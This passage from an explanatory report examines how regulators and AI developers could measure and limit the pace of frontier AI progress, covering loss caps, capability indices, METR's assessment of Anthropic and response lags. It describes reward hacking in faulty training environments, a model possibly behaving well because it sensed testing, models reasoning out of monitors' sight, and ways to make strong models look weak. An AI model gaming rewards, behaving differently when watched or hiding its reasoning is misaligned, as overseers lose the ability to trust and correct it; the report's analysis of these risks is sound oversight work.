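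Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried by either problem, because both concern when to start slowing down and they think the time has already come. That answer works for a freeze at the current loss, but letting loss fall by a set number of hundredths a year requires some idea of how much capability a drop of one hundredth represents.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki's post 12 days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim of preventing recursive self-improvement without human oversight and calls loss an excellent research tool, but loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

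Most importantly, reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. The table lists the losses of seven models and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Machine Heart reports them. The last column gives the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, as a check on Anthropic's figures. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are on different scales.

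| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

A rule that prohibited losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Measurement error doesn't account for the difference in capability, since Epoch's confidence intervals don't overlap (131 to 139 for GPT-4.5 and 144 to 149 for o3). A safety limit requires an upper bound on capability, but Kaplan thinks a model's loss provides only a rough lower bound.

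Pachocki had already conceded the general point, and Kaplan adds the size of the effect. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which makes the effect look larger still. Those two models score 126 and 152 on Epoch's public index. A cap on loss at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

The effect of a cap on loss today depends on how much further reinforcement learning can take a model whose pretraining has stopped improving. If the gains run out soon, the cap works after a delay. Larsen and colleagues don't know whether they will, but find it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then most likely build even smarter AIs despite the cap.

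### Making a strong model look weak

Another drawback of pretraining loss, according to Kaplan, is that a developer could inflate it with almost no disadvantage to itself, because customers don't buy pretraining loss and the company's own staff don't use it in their work. The developer could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) at the end of pretraining, train partly for some goal other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. Kaplan says changes like these can make the loss look worse without weakening the model that reinforcement learning produces.

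Larsen and colleagues offer a cruder trick. A highly capable model could surely do without the letter Z, but if it gave every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite.

An auditor would notice that, but the same arithmetic allows less obvious versions. A model could assign 3% of the probability in every prediction to a meaningless token, which the developer could filter out afterwards. This would raise the model's loss by 0.03, enough to hide the entire improvement between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's November model.

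To catch cheating, Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps run extra training to draw out abilities that the company had hidden. They expect auditors to spot blatant cheating. Cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating are harder. For example, a company might in good faith switch to predicting several tokens at once because it works better, and its old loss figures would then mean little.

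### Why a cap on loss favours reinforcement learning

A developer can improve a model by pretraining it better or by giving it more reinforcement learning. If a rule caps only pretraining, developers will move money, chips and researchers to reinforcement learning, where more computation can still improve the model. Kaplan expects companies to take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and train them much more afterwards. They might also move some ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where the cap doesn't apply.

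Kaplan thinks the resulting models could be more dangerous than the ones the cap prevents. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a task with a way of scoring the result. A mistake in one environment's scoring can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what its developers want, and more training magnifies the effect. Machine Heart says some recently reported alignment incidents involved faulty environments.

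The numerical evidence comes from four Claude models that went through later training in the same batch. Anthropic's automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. The comparison also varies only the strength of the pretrained model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't support the other half of the argument, that more reinforcement learning makes models worse. The evidence for that half is Anthropic's experience with faulty environments.

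Better pretraining also carries a risk, because it can make misbehaviour harder to detect. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing anything out. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the AI models developers use as monitors will improve too. Kaplan thinks it would be riskier to cap pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted, though nobody has measured the two risks on the same scale.

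### The AI Futures Project's verdict

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project two days before Kaplan's reply, analysed a simple version of the cap, under which no company trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They worry most about overhang, because researchers would keep finding better training methods while the cap was in force. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised the same concern. Someone might also steal the unused methods.

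The overhang could grow quickly. OpenAI's loss has lately been falling by about 0.16 a year. If research continued at that pace during a six-month cap, the first model afterwards could lower the loss by 0.08 in one step, nearly three times the gap between Astra and the November model.

Even so, they think the cap "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". Nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and a later burst of progress is a net loss only if it does more harm than the extra time did good. They see the cap's omission of reinforcement learning as a sign that it is incomplete. They hope that a first standard, with a reasonable third party to judge compliance, would make it easier to add further limits. They would like the cap much better if it also restricted research into pretraining methods.

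Kaplan is less optimistic because effort would meanwhile go into heavy reinforcement learning on weaker pretrained models. An incomplete cap could be worse than none if this is more dangerous than what companies do now, though the cap still provides extra time if it is only less efficient.

### Testing the finished model

A capability index reflects gains from every stage of training. Epoch's index works much like the scoring of an exam in which candidates answer different questions. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is by finding the values that best fit all the results. This lets new benchmarks replace those that have become too easy. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

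Kaplan considers an index harder to game than loss, because to get a low score a company must either make its product worse and lose customers, or deliberately misreport, which auditors are more likely to catch. But the score also depends on test conditions. In an interview on the podcast No Priors, *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), OpenAI's Noam Brown criticises standard benchmark tables for ignoring how long a model may think. A developer could submit a model with a short thinking time and later sell it with a long one, so a limit on the index has to fix the thinking time, the tools and the number of attempts. In Kaplan's own chart, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and Astra 176.4, but the test conditions differed. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one.

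The choice of benchmarks can also determine whether a developer is within the limit or over it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a speed-up in four metrics and found none in the one built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning coding. Models get only five attempts at that test and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

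An index score also comes late, because the developer has to finish a model before anyone can score it, and by then the developer's staff may be using it. A limit on released models alone would not have covered Anthropic's best internal model in November, which scored 186.3, almost 7 points above anything the company had released.

An index measures general ability. The most direct evidence of danger comes from dangerous-capability tests, such as the exploit-writing tests that OpenAI ran on Astra. These tests work better for a capability threshold, which depends on whether a model can do a certain thing, than for a speed limit, which needs a graded scale. A model might go from 5% to 100% on a set of exploits within two generations, and the test couldn't measure any growth after that. The tests also cover only the dangers someone thought of, and a developer that wants a low score can get one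 by not trying very hard to draw the ability out.

### Measuring the research

If the main fear is that AI will build better AI faster than people can follow, one could measure how AI research is done instead of what the resulting models can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research AI does, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica would also give AI's share of the work, and progress in monitoring it, at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. A rise in AI's share of the work could come before the more capable models it leads to, so tracking it may give the earliest warning.

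It is also the hardest to define. An AI agent may design an experiment, run it and write it up, with a person approving each step in a few seconds. A company that wanted to report a low figure could call that human-led research. Measuring the resulting speed-up is no easier. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), yet much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. If a limit were based on such evidence, the public would have to trust an auditor's interpretation of it.

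### Several measures together

Kaplan proposes using several measures together. Pretraining loss would still serve as an early warning. The others are a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models.

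Companies would find it harder to game several measures at once. If the index jumps while loss stays flat, an auditor can check for reinforcement learning or tampering with the loss. But the rule has to cover cases where the measures disagree. Suppose that in any quarter each of the four measures has a 10% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real jump, independently of the others. If one alarm is enough to stop the developer, false stops occur in 34% of quarters. If all four must agree, the rule catches only 41% of real jumps. If any two are enough, false stops occur in 5% of quarters and the rule catches 97% of real jumps. Real measures would do less well, because they can fail together. For instance, a jump that came purely from reinforcement learning wouldn't show up in loss.

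The ratings below are judgements from this evidence. They assume honest auditors with access to unreleased models.

| Measure | Tracks danger | Early reading | Comparable across developers | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Poorly, since better methods need less of it | Before training | Yes | Fairly, though work can move to other stages |
| Effective compute | Somewhat, but misses most gains from reinforcement learning | Before training, as an estimate | Poorly, since each company sets its own baseline | No, the multiplier is open to choice |
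| Pretraining loss | Indicates a minimum level of ability, not a maximum | After pretraining, before reinforcement learning | Only with a shared test text and a common unit | No, raising it costs almost nothing |
| Capability index | Follows general ability, not particular dangers | After all training | Yes, under identical test conditions | Fairly, since a low score usually means a worse product |
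| Dangerous-capability tests | Most directly, for known dangers | Usually after all training | Yes, with shared tests | No, half-hearted testing lowers the score |
| Speed-up of AI research | Follows the risk of runaway progress | Possibly before the next model exists | Poorly | No, companies can relabel the work |

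## Estimating how fast capabilities are rising

To calculate a speed from any of these measures, an auditor needs two readings and the time between them. Checking whether progress has sped up requires at least three readings. In practice, both require more readings because every score contains some error.

It can be easier to establish how fast capabilities are rising than how capable models are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons, which rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Plausible errors in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the time it takes for the horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the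 doubling time, but an error that grows over time does. For example, if a company gradually tunes its models to the tests, its progress will look faster than it is.

### METR at Anthropic

The most thorough estimate for a single company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They studied internal scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and surveys of employees, and held about 15 interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to go public. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have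 unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

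The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time, one before and one after a chosen model, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means progress has sped up. METR's ratio for the period since October 2025 is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) gives the newer trend in METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 for the earlier one.

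The choice of analysis matters even more than that interval suggests. The ratio ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9, depending on how METR handled the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case including the rivals makes the comparison less reliable.

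METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without that help, instead of 2 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

The 80% figure is hard to check. METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that a survey asking staff how much AI helps them provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Counting output is also unreliable. Suppose AI lets researchers write eight times as much code, and coding used to take half their time. A standard economic formula estimates that their total output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Capabilities could still rise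 much more slowly than that if experiments have to wait for chips.

Outsiders can't settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

A rule that depends on an exact speed-up would be hard to apply because the estimates are so rough. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, which is too close to 2 for anyone to measure the difference. In its *Review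 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The bend in OpenAI's loss

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

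gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go and then caught up on the computing power it had not been using. The five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for this, since outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. That timing depends partly on a guess about which model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. gw doesn't claim that the account is definitely true, only that other explanations have to beat it.

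If gw is right, METR's early slope is too low because it includes the stall, and its late slope is too high because it includes the catch-up. Averaging over both periods gives a fairer figure. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.143, or about 0.057 a year. That is more than twice the rate before the break and a little over a third of the rate after it.

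The explanations also lead to different predictions for 2027. If the cause is a backlog, the curve should flatten as the backlog runs out, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the curve should stay steep or get steeper. OpenAI's unreleased November model, which METR left out of its fit, has a loss 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the fall had not stopped by then, though little more can be inferred from one model.

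OpenAI's finished models don't show the same bend. In a research note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models differ in how well they use the additional text they write while working on a problem. That could explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index and another index, the MCI, did not. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews this type of note less thoroughly than its normal reports.

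### The public index

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The best non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year. Epoch fitted both trend lines only to models that set a record on release, using data from 1 September 2026.

Epoch also calculated that, if the trend continued, a new record on 12 November 2026 would score 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 that week, and Epoch reported a score of 174 for it in its 11 November newsletter. That is just inside the top of the interval and six points above the trend, or about five months of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon scored about the same. Two models from different companies are better evidence of a faster trend than one, but neither model has had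 a successor yet.

A model's score can also change over time. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported its score as 166. That two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress. Scores also vary by subject. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

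Fast progress on an index needn't mean equally fast progress at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models on real tasks from Epoch, and neither met the standard expected of an employee. One reason to expect such a gap is that the measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same limitation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

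### One speed-up for each developer

The three breaks in trend came at different times:

| Measure | Break | Rate before, per year | Rate after, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's public index, best model | September 2024 | 6 points | 14 points | 2.3 |
| Anthropic's internal index | October 2025 | about 15 points | 29 points | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | fall of 0.022 | fall of 0.156 | 7.1 |

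After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the first two may reflect a single doubling at each company, from training models to reason on a large scale, rather than successive doublings, one from reasoning models and another from AI helping with research. If the frontier had doubled its speed twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as it did originally, and it isn't. When the data are broken down by company, the 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year, but show one of about the same size a year later, in late 2025.

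This could also help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer, because OpenAI's speed-up would already be part of the earlier trend.

The growth rate of a total can rise even when each part grows at a constant rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, their combined growth rate rises towards tenfold, although neither company's own growth rate has changed. A regulator looking for acceleration should therefore track each developer separately as well as the frontier.

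Nostalgebraist's argument works well for late 2025, for which METR also suspects causes other than AI assistance. But the argument can't explain OpenAI's falling loss, which doesn't depend on reasoning training. It also leaves open whether AI assistance is now keeping Anthropic's line steep. The line should stay straight at its new slope if the cause is a new training method that Anthropic adopted once, but curve upwards if better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

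Capabilities may also have jumped. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a new and larger family, and dprkay found that a single jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits METR's chart quite well. METR had ruled out a jump with no change in slope. The distinction matters for a speed limit because a jump brings models much closer to a dangerous threshold once, while a steeper slope means they keep approaching it faster.

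### What a few noisy scores can show

All the scores in this example are invented. A developer's scores have risen by 15 points a year for several years. At month 0, the rate doubles to 30 points a year without the regulator knowing. The regulator tests a new model every two months, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. It estimates the rate by fitting a straight line to all the scores since month 0.

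| Month | Invented score | Score on the old trend | Estimated speed, points a year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 151 | 150 | | |
| 2 | 156 | 152.5 | 30 | −3 to 63 |
| 4 | 159 | 155 | 24 | 7 to 41 |
| 6 | 167 | 157.5 | 31 | 20 to 41 |
| 8 | 169 | 160 | 28 | 21 to 36 |
| 10 | 176 | 162.5 | 29 | 24 to 35 |

The estimate is exactly right at month 2 by chance, but its range is too wide to be useful. The range does not exclude the old speed of 15 until month 6. By then the developer has actually gained 15 points instead of 7.5.

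The width of the range depends on the standard error of the slope, which is

σ√12 / (d√(n(n² − 1))),

where σ is the error in one score, d the time between scores and n the number of scores. At month 6, with σ = 2, d = 1/6 of a year and n = 4, it is 5.4 points a year. The 95% range extends about twice that far on each side.

Testing over a longer period improves the slope estimate more than testing more often. If the regulator tested every month instead of every two, it would have seven scores by month 6, but the standard error would fall only from 5.4 to 4.5. Continuing the original schedule until month 8 would reduce it to 3.8. Halving the error in each score would halve the standard error immediately, which is a good reason to insist on identical test conditions.

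Smaller speed-ups take much longer to confirm. With a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20, the regulator has almost a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the pace by month 6. It needs about 16 months to have the same chance of detecting a 30% speed-up, which is near the low end of what METR considers possible at Anthropic.

The regulator also has to wait until month 6 to tell a single jump in the score from a lasting increase in speed. A single jump of 4 points at month 2, followed by the old speed, would give 156.5 at month 2 and 159 at month 4, which is about as close to the actual scores as a doubled speed would give. But at month 6 it would give 161.5, far below the actual 167.

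Real cases are harder because the regulator doesn't know when the change began or exactly what the old speed was. If it tries every possible starting date, it will find some breaks by chance. The curve also may not consist of straight lines. Epoch AI compared eight shapes, including ones that rise ever more steeply, by fitting each to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted later models. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of its four measures, but several curves did nearly as well on each, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. Shapes that fit the past data about equally well may give very different forecasts for next year.

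### False alarms and missed accelerations

Scientists often ask for 95% confidence before they announce an effect. A regulator has no particular reason to use that figure, because restricting a developer unnecessarily and failing to restrict one that is advancing too fast do different amounts of harm.

A false alarm slows a developer down unnecessarily, which delays useful models and may lose the company customers, but the regulator can lift the restriction when the next scores come in. If the regulator misses an acceleration, the developer can reach a capability threshold before the regulator responds. Suppose the threshold in the example is 10 points above the starting level. The regulator expects the developer to reach it in eight months, but at the doubled speed the developer reaches it in four, two months before the clear result at month 6.

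Let C be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a missed acceleration. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real acceleration is above C / (C + M). This threshold is 50% if the losses are equal and 25% if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm.

Suppose the regulator initially thought there was a 20% chance of a doubling and an 80% chance of no change. The invented scores raise the estimated chance of a doubling to 27% at month 2, lower it to 25% at month 4 and raise it to 94% at month 6. If the regulator considers a false alarm and a miss equally bad, it acts at month 6. If it considers a miss three times as bad, it acts at month 2, when it still thinks there is a 73% chance that nothing has changed. Acting then can be the right decision, but a regulator that regularly acts at such low probabilities will often be wrong, and companies and politicians will stop taking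 its alarms seriously. So the early response should impose little burden and be easy to reverse, such as a temporary cap that expires unless the next scores confirm the acceleration.

Epoch's index was in roughly this position in November 2026, with Fable 5.2 at the very top of the expected range. A regulator that required 95% confidence would have waited for several more models, but one more worried about missing an acceleration could reasonably have tightened the limit that week.

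## Finding the lag between measurement and action

A regulator that spots an acceleration and a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model both need time to act. The response lag is the time from when a capability first exists to when safeguards or a halt take effect. It has five stages: waiting for the next evaluation, running it, drawing out abilities that the first tests missed, deciding what the results mean, and building safeguards or stopping work.

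The company's staff may be using the model during all five. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR dates such models on its timeline by when most Anthropic employees got access, as Brinsa notes. Progress looks slower when only released models are counted. Adding the recent internal ones raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic's policy allows it to start using a new model internally between two risk reports and explain the decision in the later one.

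### Waiting for the test

If a developer tests for dangerous abilities every six months and an ability appears at a random time between tests, it will go unnoticed for three months on average and six at most.

Anthropic used to allow three months of improvements after pretraining before it had to test again. In October 2024 it extended this to six months, because the shorter interval had forced teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If staff start using a model the day after one coverage date, about seven months could therefore pass before the next report.

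Under a separate rule, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so a slow assessment delays the start of the 30 days.

The August report used the full 30 days. It came out on 14 August and described the company as of 15 July. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes that lag as quite a while at the current pace of progress.

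### Running the test and publishing the result

Testing can take as little as a couple of weeks. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It used its access to run a few extra tests, such as a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

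The public often waits much longer for the results:

| What METR examined | Starting point | Publication | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research | METR's observations, 23 September | 9 November | 47 |
| Risks from AI agents inside four developers | End of the study period, 16 March | 19 May | 64 |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | The report's publication, 14 August | 20 October | 67 |
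| Automated-research section of the same report | The report's publication, 14 August | 5 November | 83 |

The second row is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The third is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal report, but it took more than two months to appear. Anthropic's policy is to ask external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report.

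Publication delays slow governments and rival companies that depend on the public version of a reviewer's findings, but they need not slow the developer, which can act on the findings before publication.

### Abilities that turn up later

A first round of tests shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Better prompts, new tools, longer thinking time or further training may bring out more. Even a perfect evaluation of GPT-4o at its release couldn't have measured the capabilities that reinforcement learning later added in o3, which had pretraining of about the same quality.

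This stage has no natural end, because nobody knows when the last useful technique has been found. A developer can at least retest an internal model whenever it improves its methods, but once it has published a model's weights, other people can keep improving the model for years.

Tests that are too easy make the problem worse. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models now got nearly everything right on its best task-based tests.

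Later evidence can also be reassuring. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion in its May review because its own evaluations had by then pointed to the model's limits and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. But some of that evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so if the model had been dangerous, that evidence would have come too late to inform the decision to release it.

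### Deciding that progress has doubled

The best-documented delay in deciding what results mean concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Under the policy in force since 8 July 2026, there are two ways to meet it. The first is for the company's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

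- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a rate of progress at least double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. Extended means over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips, so that if the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

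Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it grows about 81-fold in a year at double speed, because the two ninefold gains multiply. The July version also made clear that a constant or slowing pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway improvement and admits that this has been hard to define.

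The decision was partly public because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had to tell investors about its risks. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the company's securities filing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Coverage date of the risk report |
| 12 August | METR begins its assessment inside Anthropic |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report, which puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
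| 26 October | The first filing warns that Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | An amended filing says that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that it has missed an acceleration in this way before |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and a review that finds the August report understated the acceleration |
| 9 November | Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 says that this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
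| 10 November | A second amendment says that Anthropic has met the threshold |
| 30 November | Amodei announces new measures, including a delay in training the next model |

Anthropic's statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of its research as a whole. The company based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

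Four days before that filing, Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast, which is close to what the policy describes. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

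The two readings differ on whether the doubling had already happened, and the answer depends on what the current pace is compared with. Cotra compares it with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and METR puts that ratio at about 2. But the policy also requires the current pace to be double what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, which would make the pace without AI 1.2 times the old one, and the current pace only about 1.7 times the pace without AI. With the same 80% share, the current pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one to satisfy both comparisons. That is within the range METR considers possible, so the published numbers aren't enough to determine whether the doubling had happened.

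Anthropic's policy treats an expected doubling in the rate of progress the same as an observed one. Zinner explains that this is useful because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark trend shows it, so a company that waits for the trend will always act late. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic's forecasts for future models are among the material that METR could not publish, and the filing doesn't say which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

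The word "expect" also makes it harder to justify the 88 days Anthropic took between the August report and its determination. Its private estimate in August was already just below 2. It had reasons for caution, since it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low and attributed the 2025 speed-up mainly to factors other than AI. Still, Anthropic was so close to a doubling, and believed its models were helping to keep progress fast, that it could reasonably have expected to reach 2.

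Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold on 15 July. If it had, 118 days passed before the company said so and 138 before the new measures. At its recent rate, Anthropic's internal index rises by about 11 points in 138 days. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A delay of four and a half months would then use up much of the time left to respond.

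### What follows a decision

Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists the company's plans for that point:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or other AIs;
- systematic tests of what its models are inclined to do;
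- internal testing that finds ways around its safeguards better than the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes do.

The policy doesn't specify how soon after the threshold each of these must be ready. It commits Anthropic to delay development only in certain competitive situations, for example if the company has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model. On 10 November the company was still evaluating what the determination implied. Nobody can give the full response lag for a threshold like this one, because the policy doesn't define when the response is complete.

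Stopping can be much faster than building. When OpenAI said that Astra might be at the Critical level, it immediately announced restrictions on its internal work with the model. It concluded 25 days later that Astra was at that level. During those 25 days, uncertainty was enough to keep the restrictions in place.

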